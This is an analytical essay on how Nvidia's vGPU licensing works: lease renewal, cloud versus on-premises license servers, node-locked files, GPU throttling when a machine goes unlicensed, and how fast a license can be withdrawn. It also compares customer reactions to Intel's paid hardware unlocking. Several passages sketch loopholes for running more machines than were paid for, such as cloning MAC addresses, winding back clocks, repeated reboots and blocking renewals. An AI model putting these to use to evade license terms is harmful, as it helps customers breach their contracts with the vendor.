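On a whole GPU, the administrator chooses the product by writing a number in a settings file, 0 for vApps or 2 for vWS. With vWS, a GPU from the Pascal generation (2016) or later can drive four screens of 5,120 × 2,880 pixels, while with vApps on Windows it can drive one screen of 1,280 × 1,024.

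### From purchase to a working virtual machine

Suppose a university buys 100 vGPU for Compute licenses for virtual machines that share its H100s. The purchase appears on Nvidia's Licensing Portal, a website for customers, as an entitlement, which is a record of what the university bought and when the licenses expire.

An administrator then creates a license allocation, which reserves some of those licenses for one location. The university might allocate 60 licenses to one data center and 40 to another. Since release 4.0, Nvidia has required this step for all the products on the portal. Older guides call the allocation a "license server", although it is only an entry on the portal. In the next step, the administrator deploys the allocation to the service that hands out licenses, which runs either in Nvidia's cloud or on a server on the university's premises.

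The virtual machines also need the address of that service. To provide it, the administrator creates a client configuration token, a small signed file, and copies it to each machine. VMware, whose software runs virtual machines, describes the token as a JSON Web Token, a common format of three strings separated by dots. The first two strings can be decoded and read, and they include the server's address and the token's expiry date. The third is the signature, which the driver checks.

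The same token works on any number of machines and does not count as a license. An administrator can keep a single copy on a shared network drive for all of them. A machine without a valid token still starts, but it cannot borrow a license. VMware's troubleshooting advice for deep learning virtual machines covers this case, in which the installation log shows the status "Unlicensed (Restricted)".

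Once the token is in place, the administrator restarts the licensing service on the virtual machine. The service reads the server's address from the token, registers the machine if it is new, and borrows a license over an encrypted web connection. It repeats this each time the machine boots. Nvidia's guide also describes a setting that delays borrowing until a user logs in, so that unattended desktops don't hold licenses.

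### Leases and renewal

According to the vGPU 16 guide, an administrator can set the lease length on the virtual machine to anything from 10 minutes to one week. The default is one day. The license server has its own minimum and maximum, which override a request outside that range. When a lease ends without renewal, the license becomes invalid on the machine and the server can lend it to another.

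Machines renew well before the end so that a short network failure does no harm. If L is the length of the lease and p is the fraction of it that must pass before renewal, then

time between renewals = pL

time left after a failed renewal = (1 − p)L

Nvidia's user guide for release 3.6.1 of the license system gives the example of a one-day lease that is renewed after 20% of its term. The machine renews the lease every 4.8 hours, and if the connection fails, it has 19.2 hours to reach the server again. At the same percentage, a one-week lease would leave 5.6 days to fix the network, and a ten-minute lease would leave only eight minutes.

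Short leases also put more load on the server. If a server can process r renewals per second, the number of machines it can support is

N = r × pL

with L in seconds. Nvidia measured 5 renewals per second on its smallest recommended server, which has four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. With 12-hour leases and p = 15%, each machine renews every 6,480 seconds, so the server can support 32,400 machines. Nvidia rounds this to 32,000. With ten-minute leases each machine would renew every 90 seconds, and the same server could support only 450. Daily renewal for tens of thousands of machines therefore takes very little equipment.

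### Returning a license

A virtual machine returns its license when it shuts down properly. If it crashes or is forced off, the server still counts the license as in use until the lease ends. This is a common problem for companies that create a new virtual desktop for each user and delete it at logout. Nvidia warns that these desktops do not return their licenses and that the server may run out of licenses to lend.

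Nvidia (2025) says in its release notes for vGPU 19 that such licenses stay checked out for seven days, although the default lease is one day. Seven days is the longest lease a machine can request, so the note may describe machines with that setting or date from a time when the default was longer. Nvidia suggests using a shorter lease.

An administrator can also release a license by hand, but version 3.6.1 limits how often. Each day, the administrator can release individual leases for up to 10% of the licenses on the server. A separate bulk release works five times before the customer has to reset it through Nvidia's portal.

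Nvidia does not explain these limits, but they make a simple form of cheating harder. The university could start 100 machines, release all their leases on the server, and start 100 more. The first 100 might keep working until their next renewal. With unlimited releases, the university could repeat this all day and run far more machines than it had paid for. Nvidia does allow a small excess, in that a server that has lent all its 100 licenses can lend 10 more for a limited time. The customer cannot change that allowance.

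The server keeps a history of leases, which administrators can export as a spreadsheet file listing the product, the machine and the times of borrowing and return. Like Intel's meter, this history records time but not how much computing a machine did. It is also much easier to lose than the meter's records, because on a customer's own server the administrator decides how long to keep it, and the software deletes all of it when free disk space falls below 1 GB. Nvidia therefore could not rely on it to audit a customer who wanted to hide something.

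### Nvidia's server, the customer's server or a file

Nvidia's cloud server, the Cloud License Service (CLS), is the easiest to set up. The customer clicks a button to deploy the allocation and has nothing to install or maintain. Nvidia runs the entire service, and customers cannot restart it themselves. The virtual machines must be able to reach it over the internet, directly or through an intermediary server.

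Some organizations do not allow that, so Nvidia also offers the Delegated License Service (DLS), software that the customer runs on its own premises. A DLS has no connection to the portal, so the administrator downloads the allocation as a file and uploads it to the DLS, which then lends licenses over the internal network. To register a DLS on an air-gapped network (one with no outside connection), the administrator copies its identification number by hand and enters it on the portal. The customer can run up to nine DLS servers as a cluster, in which one lends licenses and another takes over if it fails.

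A customer that runs a DLS controls the machine that counts its licenses. An administrator who copied the server might be able to lend every license twice. As one precaution, Nvidia's software detects when a customer has restored a DLS from an earlier snapshot after a failed upgrade, and refuses to create new client configuration tokens. To lift the block, the administrator has to download a reset file from the portal. Nvidia mentions only new tokens in its warning, so machines that already have one can probably keep borrowing licenses.

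Nvidia describes the DLS as a hardened environment with strictly controlled access, but Nvidia cannot lock the customer out completely. The software includes open-source libraries that their licenses allow users to replace, so Nvidia provides an account with the privileges to do so. If an administrator changes those libraries, the server creates a file recording the change, and the customer loses Nvidia's support for that server.

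Since vGPU 15, Nvidia has offered node-locked licenses for machines that cannot reach either kind of server. The administrator enters the machine's network address, selects the products and downloads a license file for that machine. The administrator then copies the file to the machine, reboots it and has nothing to renew until the purchased license expires. Before release 4.0, customers had to set up a CLS or DLS first, even if no machine would ever contact it. The portal can now generate the file directly from an allocation.

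### Time limits and clocks

The different files and licenses expire on very different schedules:

| What expires | Time limit | What the customer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | 10 minutes to 1 week, by default 1 day | Nothing, if the machine can renew it |
| Client configuration token | By default 12 years | Creates a new token for new machines |
| Allocation file on a DLS | Up to 3 years from download | Downloads a new file from the portal |
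| Node-locked file not yet installed | By default 1 year | Generates a new file |
| Node-locked license in use | Expiry date of the entitlement | Renews or buys again |

Tokens lasted 30 days in release 1.0 and six months in release 1.0.1, before Nvidia extended them to 12 years in release 1.1. In release 4.0, a DLS administrator can also create a token that never expires, though some older drivers do not accept one. Even a short-lived token would not give Nvidia much control over existing virtual machines, because each machine checks the token's validity only once, and the token then remains valid for as long as that machine exists.

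For a customer with a DLS, the three-year limit gives Nvidia more control than the one-day lease. The university's machines may renew their leases every few hours, but they do so with the university's own server. Nvidia gets to decide again only when the university needs a new allocation file or its purchased licenses expire. Nvidia introduced the three-year limit with DLS release 3.4, and vGPU 18 and later drivers require at least that release, so customers who want current drivers have to accept the limit.

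Enforcing an expiry date requires a trustworthy clock. If the clocks of the virtual machine and the license server differ by more than 10 minutes, a license request fails with the message "The allowed time to process response has expired". Nvidia still listed this error among its known issues in November 2026. Most customers who see it probably have a badly set clock, but the check also makes it harder to reuse an old reply from the server. According to Nvidia's troubleshooting advice, a machine may also fail to get a license if its clock is set too far back.

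With a CLS, Nvidia controls the server's clock, so a customer who turns back a virtual machine's clock soon creates a mismatch between the two. With a DLS, the customer sets both clocks and could turn them back by the same amount, which would defeat the ten-minute check. The DLS might detect this another way, such as by storing the latest time it has recorded, but Nvidia does not document such a check. A machine with a node-locked license has no server clock for comparison. Intel's master counter was more robust in this respect because a customer could not turn it back.

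### How the system identifies a machine

By default, the license server identifies a virtual machine by the first valid MAC address it finds. A MAC address is a 48-bit number, such as 00:00:5E:00:53:10, that identifies a network adapter. The adapter in a virtual machine is usually simulated, and the hypervisor's administrator can give it almost any address.

If an honest customer's virtual machine crashes and restarts with different network settings, the server may mistakenly treat it as a new machine and lend it a second license. Nvidia provides a setting that specifies which address the server should use.

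Other customers want several machines to share a MAC address. For desktops that don't persist after logout, Nvidia recommends a configuration that gives a new desktop the MAC address of an old one. The license server has an option to cancel any license already issued to a MAC address before it issues another to the same address. Administrators can have the server compare host names too, but these are as easy to change as MAC addresses.

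The weakness matters most for node-locked licenses, because no server is involved that could detect two machines with the same address. The index supplied with Nvidia's license files identifies each machine only by its MAC address. If the files contain no other identifier, a customer could create a second virtual machine with that address on a separate network and use the same file there. Nvidia's contract terms make the license non-transferable, so it would have a legal claim if it discovered the copying.

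None of these methods ties a license to a particular GPU. When an administrator moves a virtual machine to another server, its MAC address normally moves with it, so the virtual machine can keep its license on a different GPU. This suits customers who pay for a number of virtual machines and do not care which GPU each one uses. But the license server would not detect that a company had sold an H100 or shipped it abroad, as long as the virtual machines that borrowed licenses kept their MAC addresses.

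Adding the GPU's serial number to the license would help only a little. The virtual machine in Nvidia's sample status report has no access to a serial number and shows "N/A" instead. Even if it had access, the server would rely on software the customer controls to report the number truthfully. To bind a license to a chip, Nvidia would need the GPU to prove its identity with a secret key that the customer cannot copy. The GPU would also have to check the license itself, as Intel's processors did.

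## What an Nvidia GPU does when its license lapses or is withdrawn

A virtual machine that cannot get a license still starts, and its Nvidia GPU works at full speed for the first 20 minutes. The driver then restricts it in stages. In its guide to vGPU 16, Nvidia gives this schedule for the graphics products (vPC, vWS and vApps), counted from the time the machine boots and loads the driver:

| Time without a license | Frame rate | CUDA programs |
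|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes | Normal | Normal |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Fail |

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for running general computations on its GPUs, and most AI programs depend on it. Nvidia does not specify how much slower CUDA becomes after 20 minutes. After 24 hours, a program that calls a CUDA function gets an error. The driver also limits how much of the GPU's resources a program can reserve, so some applications report errors at startup. For an office worker, 15 frames per second makes scrolling jerky, and at 3 frames per second the screen can take a third of a second to show a mouse movement.

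An unlicensed machine keeps requesting a license. In Nvidia's sample logs from 2018, a machine that could not reach its server tried again every 12 to 18 seconds, and one whose server had no licenses left tried about every 100 seconds. Once the machine gets a license, the GPU returns to full capability, although programs that started during the slowdown may need a restart. Windows shows users a pop-up when a license is missing, while Linux only records a message in the log.

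### Rules for vGPU for Compute

vGPU for Compute slows down in only one stage, dropping to an "idle level" after 20 minutes. But a machine that already has a license and then loses contact with its license server gets a much longer grace period. It keeps full function for seven days if it uses Nvidia's cloud server (CLS). The customer can change that period if the server is on the customer's premises (DLS).

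Nvidia's guides differ on how long a machine can go without contact with a license server. The vGPU 16 guide allows the graphics products one day, the same as the default lease, before the user gets a warning that the license has expired. A later edition, the *Client Licensing User Guide*, keeps the steps at 20 minutes and 24 hours. According to Nvidia's license system FAQ, a machine behaves the same way whether it loses contact with a CLS or a DLS.

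The seven-day grace period for vGPU for Compute is harder to reconcile with the one-day lease in Nvidia's sample status report for that product. The grace period may start when contact is lost, or when the lease ends, for a total of eight days.

It is also unclear how quickly a graphics machine slows down if it loses its license after running with one for a month. Nvidia counts the stages from boot. Taken literally, that means the machine is already past 24 hours and drops straight to 3 frames per second, but the driver might instead start a new count when the license lapses.

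Counting from boot may also leave a loophole. Nvidia does not document any record of earlier unlicensed sessions, so a machine that restarts after every 20 minutes of use might never slow down. If each restart took four minutes, the machine would have full function for 20 of every 24 minutes, or 83% of the time. Few desktop users would tolerate this, but a program that saves its progress could resume after each restart. To close the loophole, the driver would need to keep a count that survives restarts and that the customer cannot reset.

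### Where only the contract applies

For some uses, only the contract requires a license, and the driver never slows the GPU even if the customer has not paid. These uses include running ordinary PC applications on a whole GPU and sharing a GPU through Microsoft RemoteFX or VMware vSGA. A customer with only these uses does not need a license server.

Nvidia's status command reports these machines as licensed anyway, so "Licensed" can mean either that a server has lent the machine a license or only that the driver does not require one. An auditor would have to compare the machines in use with the customer's purchases.

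In the Linux settings file, the value for vApps on a whole GPU is 0, which a comment describes as "for unlicensed state". The driver therefore probably treats a customer who has paid for vApps the same as one who has not, so nothing on the machine would change if Nvidia withdrew a paying customer's rights. A whole H100 used for standard computing would also be unaffected, because that use needs no vGPU license.

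### How long a withdrawal takes

Nvidia documents no command that it can send to a running machine to cancel its license. The machine opens the connection to the license server, and the server answers. To revoke a license, the issuer therefore has to refuse the next renewal and wait for the current lease to end. If a lease has length L and the machine renews it after a fraction p of that time, then at the moment of withdrawal

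(1 − p)L ≤ time left on the lease ≤ L

Suppose a university has four years left on its purchased licenses when Nvidia withdraws the university's right to use them at noon on day 0. The university does not falsify the time on its clocks but otherwise does what it can to keep its machines running.

If the university uses a CLS, Nvidia runs the server and can refuse every renewal from noon onward. With one-day leases that renew after 20% of the term, each machine has 19.2 to 24 hours left on its lease at noon, so the machines lose their licenses between 7:12 a.m. and noon on day 1. If the driver then starts a new 20-minute count, the last graphics machine slows down at 12:20 p.m. that day, and its CUDA programs fail at noon on day 2. An administrator who had chosen one-week leases could have kept some licenses until noon on day 7.

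A machine with vGPU for Compute might keep full function for longer. Nvidia says the seven-day grace period applies when a machine loses contact with the license server, but does not say whether it also applies when the server refuses a renewal. The university could avoid a refusal by blocking the connection to the server at noon. Its GPUs would then keep full function until noon on day 7, or day 8 if the grace period starts only after the lease ends.

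If the university uses a DLS, the withdrawal has no immediate effect, because the DLS has no connection to Nvidia. It continues to renew leases until its allocation file expires, three years after the download. If the university downloaded the file on the morning of the withdrawal, the DLS could grant a final one-day lease almost three years later, just before the file expires.

A machine with a node-locked file never contacts a server and keeps its license until the purchase expires, four years later. Nvidia does not mention the three-year limit in its instructions for these files.

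| Setup | What has to run out | Latest time at which performance falls |
|---|---|---|
| CLS, graphics vGPU | One-day lease, then 20 minutes | 12:20 p.m. on day 1 |
| CLS, vGPU for Compute | Seven-day grace period | Noon on day 7 or 8 |
| DLS | Allocation file, then the last lease | About three years and one day |
| Node-locked file | Purchased license | Four years |

If the university had one year left on its purchase, the delay would be about a year with either a DLS or a node-locked file. Nvidia therefore controls customers whose machines never contact it mainly through the length of the purchase. Nvidia could withdraw licenses faster by selling them a month at a time, but customers would have to install new files every month.

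### Ending a lease early

The customer's own administrator can act faster than Nvidia. Shutting down a virtual machine stops its use of the GPU immediately.

An administrator can also disable a license server or a single license pool, which is a group of licenses reserved for certain users. According to Nvidia, a disabled server or pool cannot lend licenses, so the university could cut off one department by disabling its pool, without affecting the others. Machines that already have a lease probably keep it until it ends. Nvidia tells administrators to disable the server before routine changes, such as creating a pool, which would be impractical during working hours if it cut off every running machine.

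A forced release makes a license available on the server at once. Nvidia recommends it for machines that crashed or no longer exist, and does not explain what happens to a machine that is still running. Such a machine presumably continues until its next renewal, up to 4.8 hours later in the university's case. It might then borrow another license, so the administrator would also have to disable the pool to prevent that.

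To return licenses from a DLS, the administrator removes them on that server, exports a return file and uploads it to Nvidia's portal. Nvidia provides no way to remove them through the portal.

Nvidia sets no limit on forced releases of node-locked licenses, but a release changes only the server's record. The license file stays on the machine, so an administrator could apparently release a license, create a new file for a second machine and leave the first machine running.

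Some customers do not control their licenses. Nvidia says the cloud company provides the license on Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud, so that company could presumably cut off a customer without involving Nvidia.

### When paying customers lose their licenses

The driver slows an unlicensed GPU even if the customer has paid and something else has gone wrong. One common cause is a machine that crashes or disappears without returning its license. The number of licenses that are out of use for this reason is roughly

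licenses stuck = crashes per day × lease length in days

A test lab with ten crashes a day would have about 70 licenses unavailable at any time if leases lasted seven days, and about ten if they lasted one day. If the lab owned 100 licenses and needed 50, it would run out with seven-day leases.

The seven-day wait described in Nvidia's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off* (2025) probably dates from the older license server. In *License Server*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the user forbsy asked how to free licenses from machines that no longer existed. A member of Nvidia's support team confirmed that leases on the older server lasted seven days by default.

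The older server had once let administrators free a license by marking its machine as destroyed. According to a reply in the thread, Flexera, which supplied the software, had removed the option. Nvidia's support team offered a 17-step workaround that involved removing the licenses from the server's record on the portal, stopping the license service, deleting its stored data, and then assigning and installing the licenses again. One customer who rebuilt a server this way also had to restart all the virtual machines.

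Luk (2021), an administrator who wrote about the same problem with virtual desktops, found no way to release individual licenses on the server, from the command line or through Nvidia's website. Luk could either shorten the lease or remove all the licenses allocated to the desktops. The forced release in the current system solves this problem for a customer with a few stuck licenses.

Software updates can also leave paying customers without a working license. Drivers from vGPU 18 and AI Enterprise 6 onward require license server release 3.4 or later. Nvidia warned customers about this in the server's release notes and urged them to upgrade the server as soon as possible. An administrator who updated the drivers first would have seen the machines start normally and slow down 20 minutes later. Nvidia's *grid software quick start guide* lists another known issue, in which licensing fails after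 someone upgrades the Linux driver on a machine that already has a license.

Other failures come from dates and clocks. Nvidia's troubleshooting page *Licensing Issues* describes machines that borrow a license on the day a purchase expires and then cannot renew it. Machines that borrowed earlier switch to the customer's next purchase, so Nvidia advises customers to borrow licenses at least a day before the old purchase expires. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, a request can also be refused if the machine or server misses a daylight saving change, because its clock is then an hour off and the system tolerates only ten minutes.

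If the license server fails and stays down, machines that are already running work normally until their leases expire, but machines that start during the outage slow down after 20 minutes. For example, if a company's server fails at 7 a.m. and 500 employees start their virtual desktops at 9, all 500 desktops slow down at 9:20, while a desktop that stayed on overnight still works normally. Nvidia's system can email administrators about failed renewals and expiring licenses, but only if the customer sets up the alerts.

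### Backup servers

Customers can reduce the risk of an outage with a cluster of DLS servers, in which the main server continually copies its lending records to the others. If the main server stops responding, runs out of memory or disk space, or fails too many requests, a backup takes over. In a cluster of three or more servers, the backup that has been running longest takes over. The customer can also give the cluster a shared network address that moves to the new main server, so the virtual machines don't need new settings.

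A backup can help a great deal if failures are independent. Suppose each server is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Both servers in a pair would be down at once

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. In practice two servers often share a power supply or a network, so the real figure would be higher. After one server in a pair fails, the customer also has no backup until it is repaired. And a second server does not help if the allocation file has expired or the new drivers reject the server software, because both servers normally have the same file and software.

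Upgrades are another reason to run a cluster. During one type of upgrade, a DLS without a backup cannot lend or renew licenses, while the main server in a cluster continues to do both.

Customers cannot include Nvidia's cloud license service (CLS) in a cluster, so those who use it depend on Nvidia to keep it running. On its status page, Nvidia (2025) reported 100.0% uptime for the service over the 90 days to April 19. Rounding to one decimal place could hide about an hour of downtime. The figure also excludes failures in the customer's own internet connection, which have the same effect on the machines as an outage at Nvidia.

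### Fast withdrawal or protection from outages

A short grace period lets the issuer withdraw a license quickly, but it also means that a brief outage can stop paying customers. Let g be any grace period that a machine gets after its lease ends. The longest time a machine can keep full function after a withdrawal is

W = L + g

The longest outage that every running machine can survive at full function is

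T = (1 − p)L + g

Subtracting the second from the first gives

W − T = pL

which is the time between renewals. Adding a day to the grace period therefore adds a day to both W and T. More frequent renewals bring T closer to W, but T cannot exceed it. An issuer cannot guarantee withdrawal within a day and also let every machine work through a week-long outage.

The reason is that a machine that gets no answer from the server cannot tell a broken network from one the customer has disconnected. The issuer could send a signed refusal that ended the license immediately, and keep the long grace period for machines that get no answer. This would speed up withdrawal for customers who stayed connected, but a customer who expected a refusal could block it and still have the full time W.

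Short leases can cause a lot of downtime. Suppose 1,000 GPUs lose access to their license server for 24 hours. Each GPU normally renews its lease when 20% of it has elapsed, renewals are spread evenly over time, and a GPU stops as soon as its lease ends.

| Lease | Longest delay after withdrawal | GPU-hours lost in a 24-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 23,850 |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 2,400 |
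| 1 week | 7 days | 0 |

At a hypothetical price of $3 per GPU-hour, the outage would cost about $71,600 with ten-minute leases and $7,200 with one-day leases. A single job that needed all 1,000 GPUs at once would lose more, because it would stop when the first lease ended. With one-day leases, that could happen after 19.2 hours, which would double the loss to 4,800 GPU-hours, or $14,400.

Nvidia has little reason to prefer short leases. Giving an extra week to a customer who stops paying for a one-year license costs Nvidia about 2% of a year's price, but if it cuts off a paying hospital or university because of a network fault, it may lose the customer. It therefore lets administrators choose leases of up to a week and gives disconnected vGPU for Compute machines seven days. An issuer that needed to stop a particular use within minutes would need much shorter leases and a far more reliable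 license service.

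## How customers received the two systems

Nvidia's licenses burden customers far more than Intel's did, because machines have to keep renewing them. Yet Nvidia still sells vGPU licenses, while Intel dropped On Demand after two generations of processors. The daily burden of a license therefore does not explain why only Nvidia's system lasted.

### The Upgrade Service of 2010

Intel first tried paid unlocking on the Pentium G6951, a desktop processor with two cores and 3 MB of working cache, the fast memory on the chip. For $50, its owner could unlock a fourth megabyte and Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at a time. The owner bought a card with a code on it, ran a 4 MB program, typed in the code and restarted the computer (Burt, 2010, *Intel to Pilot Chip Upgrade Program*). Intel piloted the upgrade in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Spain, according to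 The Register's *Intel trials downloadable CPU upgrades* (2010), and the PC maker Gateway took part.

The upgrade was a poor deal for anyone who planned ahead. WikiChip's *Upgrade Service* cites a reviewer who found that a Core i3, the next processor up, cost only $15 more than the Pentium, so buying one from the start saved $35 compared with buying the Pentium and the upgrade card. The card made more sense for people who already had the Pentium, perhaps in a used or gifted computer, and would otherwise have had to replace the chip. WikiChip adds that the upgrade was tied to the motherboard rather than the processor, so an owner who replaced the motherboard lost the upgrade and had to request a new code.

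Critics objected before many people could have bought a card. Burt reported that the writer Cory Doctorow called the idea "fundamentally anti-private-property". Doctorow thought PCs had become valuable because outsiders owned their machines outright and so could find new uses for them. He argued that if a vendor can decide after the sale which parts of a product the buyer may use, only companies really own anything. Robertson (2010), in *Intel's test*, compared the offer to buying a house and learning that it has a secret rooftop deck that costs extra. Intel's spokesman George Alfs answered that the upgrade saved people from buying a new system or taking the old one to a shop.

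The Register doubted that this anger was a good guide to sales. It observed that the people most upset were the least likely to buy such a computer, and that they mainly feared a precedent for the processors they did buy. Robertson said the opinion of PC makers mattered more to Intel, and that they might not welcome a service that helped customers put off buying a new PC.

Intel responded to the criticism by expanding the program. In 2011 it added three more processors and sold the upgrades through resellers that served small businesses and set their own prices. The upgrade raised the clock speed of one of these processors, the Core i3-2102, from 3.1 to 3.6 GHz. An Intel spokesperson quoted in CRN's *Intel Adds Core i3, Pentium Processors To Upgrade Service Program* called the reception of the pilot "generally positive" and the cost of running it negligible. CRN also asked two companies that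 build computers for businesses about the upgrades. Tim Ulmen of Midwest IT saw a possible new source of revenue, but Todd Swank of Nor-Tech could not imagine presenting the upgrade to a customer as a benefit.

WikiChip says the service ended in 2013, though other accounts say 2011. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* says Intel limited the service to one model and quickly dropped it after a hostile reaction. That does not fit with Intel's expansion of the service in 2011. Intel may still have ended the service because few people bought it, but nobody has published sales figures.

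### From the first Linux patches to the end of On Demand

The public learned of Intel's next attempt on September 24, 2021, when Box (2021), in *[PATCH 1/2] Documentation*, proposed a Linux driver for a "post manufacturing mechanism for activating additional silicon features". The message explained how software would load a license but did not name a feature, a processor or a price. In early 2022 Intel was still describing the scheme as an experiment that might lead to nothing, according to TechRadar's *Intel software-defined silicon to debut with the next version of Linux*.

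Intel adopted the name On Demand in late 2022, shortly before the first processors that supported it went on sale. It was still developing the system in mid-2024, when its engineers submitted Linux code for attestation and for the BIOS lock. But the first Granite Rapids Xeon 6 processors, released that September, did not offer On Demand. Killian confirms in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* that the Xeon 600 workstation chips of 2026 also lack it.

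Phoronix noticed in February 2026 that Intel had archived the repository three months earlier, and other outlets repeated its report. None quoted an explanation from Intel, and TechRadar noted that the company made no formal announcement. Intel kept its support page on the fifth-generation accelerators, which lists Intel's last review as February 9, 2026, so the company was probably still supporting customers who had the feature.

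Intel kept building the accelerators into its processors. The Next Platform's *Intel Rounds Out "Granite Rapids" Xeon 6 With A Slew Of Chips* reports that every Granite Rapids processor has them in two input/output chiplets, small pieces of silicon beside the cores. A post on the bargain-hunting forum OzBargain, *Intel Xeon 6700P and 6500P 1S & 2S SKUs Released*, cites ServeTheHome as saying that Intel enabled all the accelerators on two large Xeon 6 series. If that is right, the price of those chips now includes the accelerators Intel had tried to sell separately.

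Workstation customers did less well. On the Xeon 600, Intel turned off QuickAssist, the load balancer and the analytics accelerator, and left on only the streaming accelerator, according to SemiAccurate's *Intel Launches 11 Granite Rapids Based Xeon 600 Workstation CPUs* (2026). Without On Demand, owners cannot pay to turn on the other three. An owner who wanted QuickAssist would have been better off if Intel had sold a license for it, but SemiAccurate mentions the disabled circuits under "technical minutia and trivia".

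### The objections and Intel's case

In 2022 readers of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, argued about whether a customer who buys a processor has bought all of it. In *Thoughts on software-defined silicon*, nybble41 (2022) compared On Demand to buying a building and getting a key to only the first two floors. The building's owner may break the locks on the upper floors, nybble41 added, but the locks on a chip are much harder to break. Tom's Hardware summarized the same complaint as having to pay for the features twice.

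Intel could reply that customers pay for what a chip does, not for each circuit inside it. That reply works if the locked chip is cheaper than it would otherwise have been, as in the example of damaged goods. But ServeTheHome found no discount, and likened the chip to a razor sold at a premium because it could take premium blades. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told HPCwire that accelerators take up space that could hold cores. If so, customers who never unlocked an accelerator also gave up cores that the processor could have had in its place.

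On Demand also made prices harder to compare. To compare Intel with AMD, a buyer had to add the price of any licenses to the price of Intel's chip. License prices depended on the seller and on whether the customer paid once or by use, and HPCwire could not get Intel to explain them at launch. One reader of ServeTheHome's review asked whether any tool could identify which accelerators would help with a given workload. Without such a tool, a buyer who knew the price of a license might not know whether it was worth buying.

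Customers also had reason to worry about how long they could buy and keep features. Another ServeTheHome reader warned that Intel might not renew a subscription. The end of On Demand supports part of this worry. Intel archived the project less than three years after launch, and companies often keep servers for five years or more. A permanent license should keep working, but a customer who bought a processor in 2023, planning to add a feature in 2027, may find that nobody sells the license anymore. Killian hoped someone would find a way to unlock the processors once Intel stopped supporting them.

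Intel's case rests on uncertainty. Suppose a company does not know whether its software will ever use an accelerator. Let P be the extra price of a chip with the accelerator already on, A the price of activating it later, c the company's own cost of ordering and installing the license, and q the chance that it will need the accelerator. If it waits, it pays q(A + c) on average, so waiting is cheaper when

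q < P / (A + c)

With invented prices of P = $500 and A = $600, and c = $150, waiting is cheaper if the chance of needing the accelerators is less than two in three. That could have been true for many companies in 2023, when little software used them. Intel also told ServeTheHome that some customers wanted to move spending from their capital budget to their operating budget, which pay-per-use would let them do. Lisa Spelman, who ran Intel's Xeon business, said that an accelerator uses no energy when it is off, and that even cars now come with features to buy later.

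Byrne thought few buyers would benefit from being able to decide later. A small company spends about as much staff time on a license for two processors as a large one does on a license for two thousand, so its cost per processor, c, is high. If c were $900 in the example, waiting would save money only if the chance of needing the accelerator, q, were below one in three. A very large buyer has a low c, but it can test its software before ordering thousands of chips, so it already knows whether q is close to 0 or close to 1 and gains little from waiting.

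### Did the backlash end On Demand?

Most of the anger on record comes from journalists and people who commented on their articles. One reader under ServeTheHome's review called On Demand artificial scarcity, and another called it a waste of engineering and silicon. It is unclear whether either reader buys servers professionally. No named customer has publicly praised On Demand or explained why it refused it. TechSpot said it would be interesting to hear from some of the customers who, according to Intel, had asked for such features.

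Two 2026 articles claim more than their evidence supports. TechRadar, citing TechPowerUp, wrote that large cloud companies showed little interest in paying to unlock hardware they owned. TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative* argued that an added fee made little sense for companies that buy processors in such volume, and that this contributed to Intel's decision. That is plausible, but neither article names a cloud company or gives the number of licenses sold. These reports all trace back to Phoronix's discovery of the archived repository, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware was more careful and said it was unclear whether the program ever took off.

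Byrne's explanation deserves more weight because it dates from 2023, before anyone knew how On Demand would end. Byrne expected a loud and furious reaction, but predicted that the program would fade because of its administrative costs. It did fade, though that does not prove those costs were the reason, since other causes would have produced the same result.

Demand for Intel's accelerators was weak. They could bring large benefits where software supported them, and Intel reported that its analytics accelerator made the database RocksDB up to three times as fast as on the previous generation of Xeon, but much software did not support them. Patel told HPCwire that many of the workloads did not exist yet, and Jim McGregor, an analyst at Tirias Research, expected business customers to need several years to get used to choosing accelerators. Intel probably made this worse by turning accelerators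 off, because developers have less reason to support hardware that works in only some of their customers' servers, and without that support customers have less reason to unlock it. A ServeTheHome reader called the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another suggested that Intel should have turned on one copy of each accelerator in every processor and sold licenses for the rest, so that customers could find out what they were paying for.

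Competition made it easier for customers to refuse Intel On Demand. AMD charged no fees to unlock features and sold processors with more cores, and customers who wanted fast encryption or compression could buy an add-in card instead. ServeTheHome wrote that Intel probably made the plan when it had more than 97% of the server market. By the end of 2024 AMD was selling about a quarter of all server processors, so Intel could lose more from one canceled processor order than it earned from several licenses.

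Intel was also cutting costs. In late 2025 it began to abandon dozens of public software projects, from a library for its graphics chips to a system that predicts when machines need maintenance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shutters open-source evangelism program and archives key community projects*. Because Intel archived so many projects, the archiving of On Demand's repository is weak evidence that On Demand had failed especially badly. But these cuts came too late to explain why the first Granite Rapids processors lacked On Demand a year earlier. Intel had announced an earlier round of cuts, including about 15% of its jobs, in August 2024, but that was only weeks before those processors came out, and it must have settled most of their features by then.

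Intel most likely ended On Demand because too few customers bought licenses to justify running it, at a time when Intel could not risk giving buyers another reason to consider AMD. Anger at the program may have contributed by deterring some buyers, but no evidence on record shows that it deterred enough of them to matter, and Intel had kept its Upgrade Service running despite similar anger in 2010.

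### Why Nvidia's customers kept paying

When Tom's Hardware reported the end of On Demand, one reader commented that even Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was not charging for features this way. Another replied that Nvidia does have a license server for virtualization. The exchange suggests one reason Nvidia has avoided a similar scandal. Most people who buy its GPUs use whole ones and never need a vGPU license, so they may not know it exists.

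Those who do need one have complained for years, and in this case some of the complaints come from paying customers. Luk and forbsy had licenses stuck on deleted machines and wanted the licenses back, but neither objected to licensing itself. Customers with that complaint are easier to keep than people who reject licensing altogether.

Customers also complain about price. Suppose a $6,000 GPU serves 30 office desktops for five years, and each desktop needs a license at $50 a year. The hardware costs $200 per desktop and the license $250. An administrator may well resent paying more for permission to share the GPU than for the GPU itself, but the $450 total is still far less than the cost of a separate server GPU for every employee. The AI Enterprise subscription, which covers vGPU for Compute, had a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year in 2024. Nvidia included five years of it with some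 versions of the H100, so buyers of those versions did not have to decide separately whether to pay for it.

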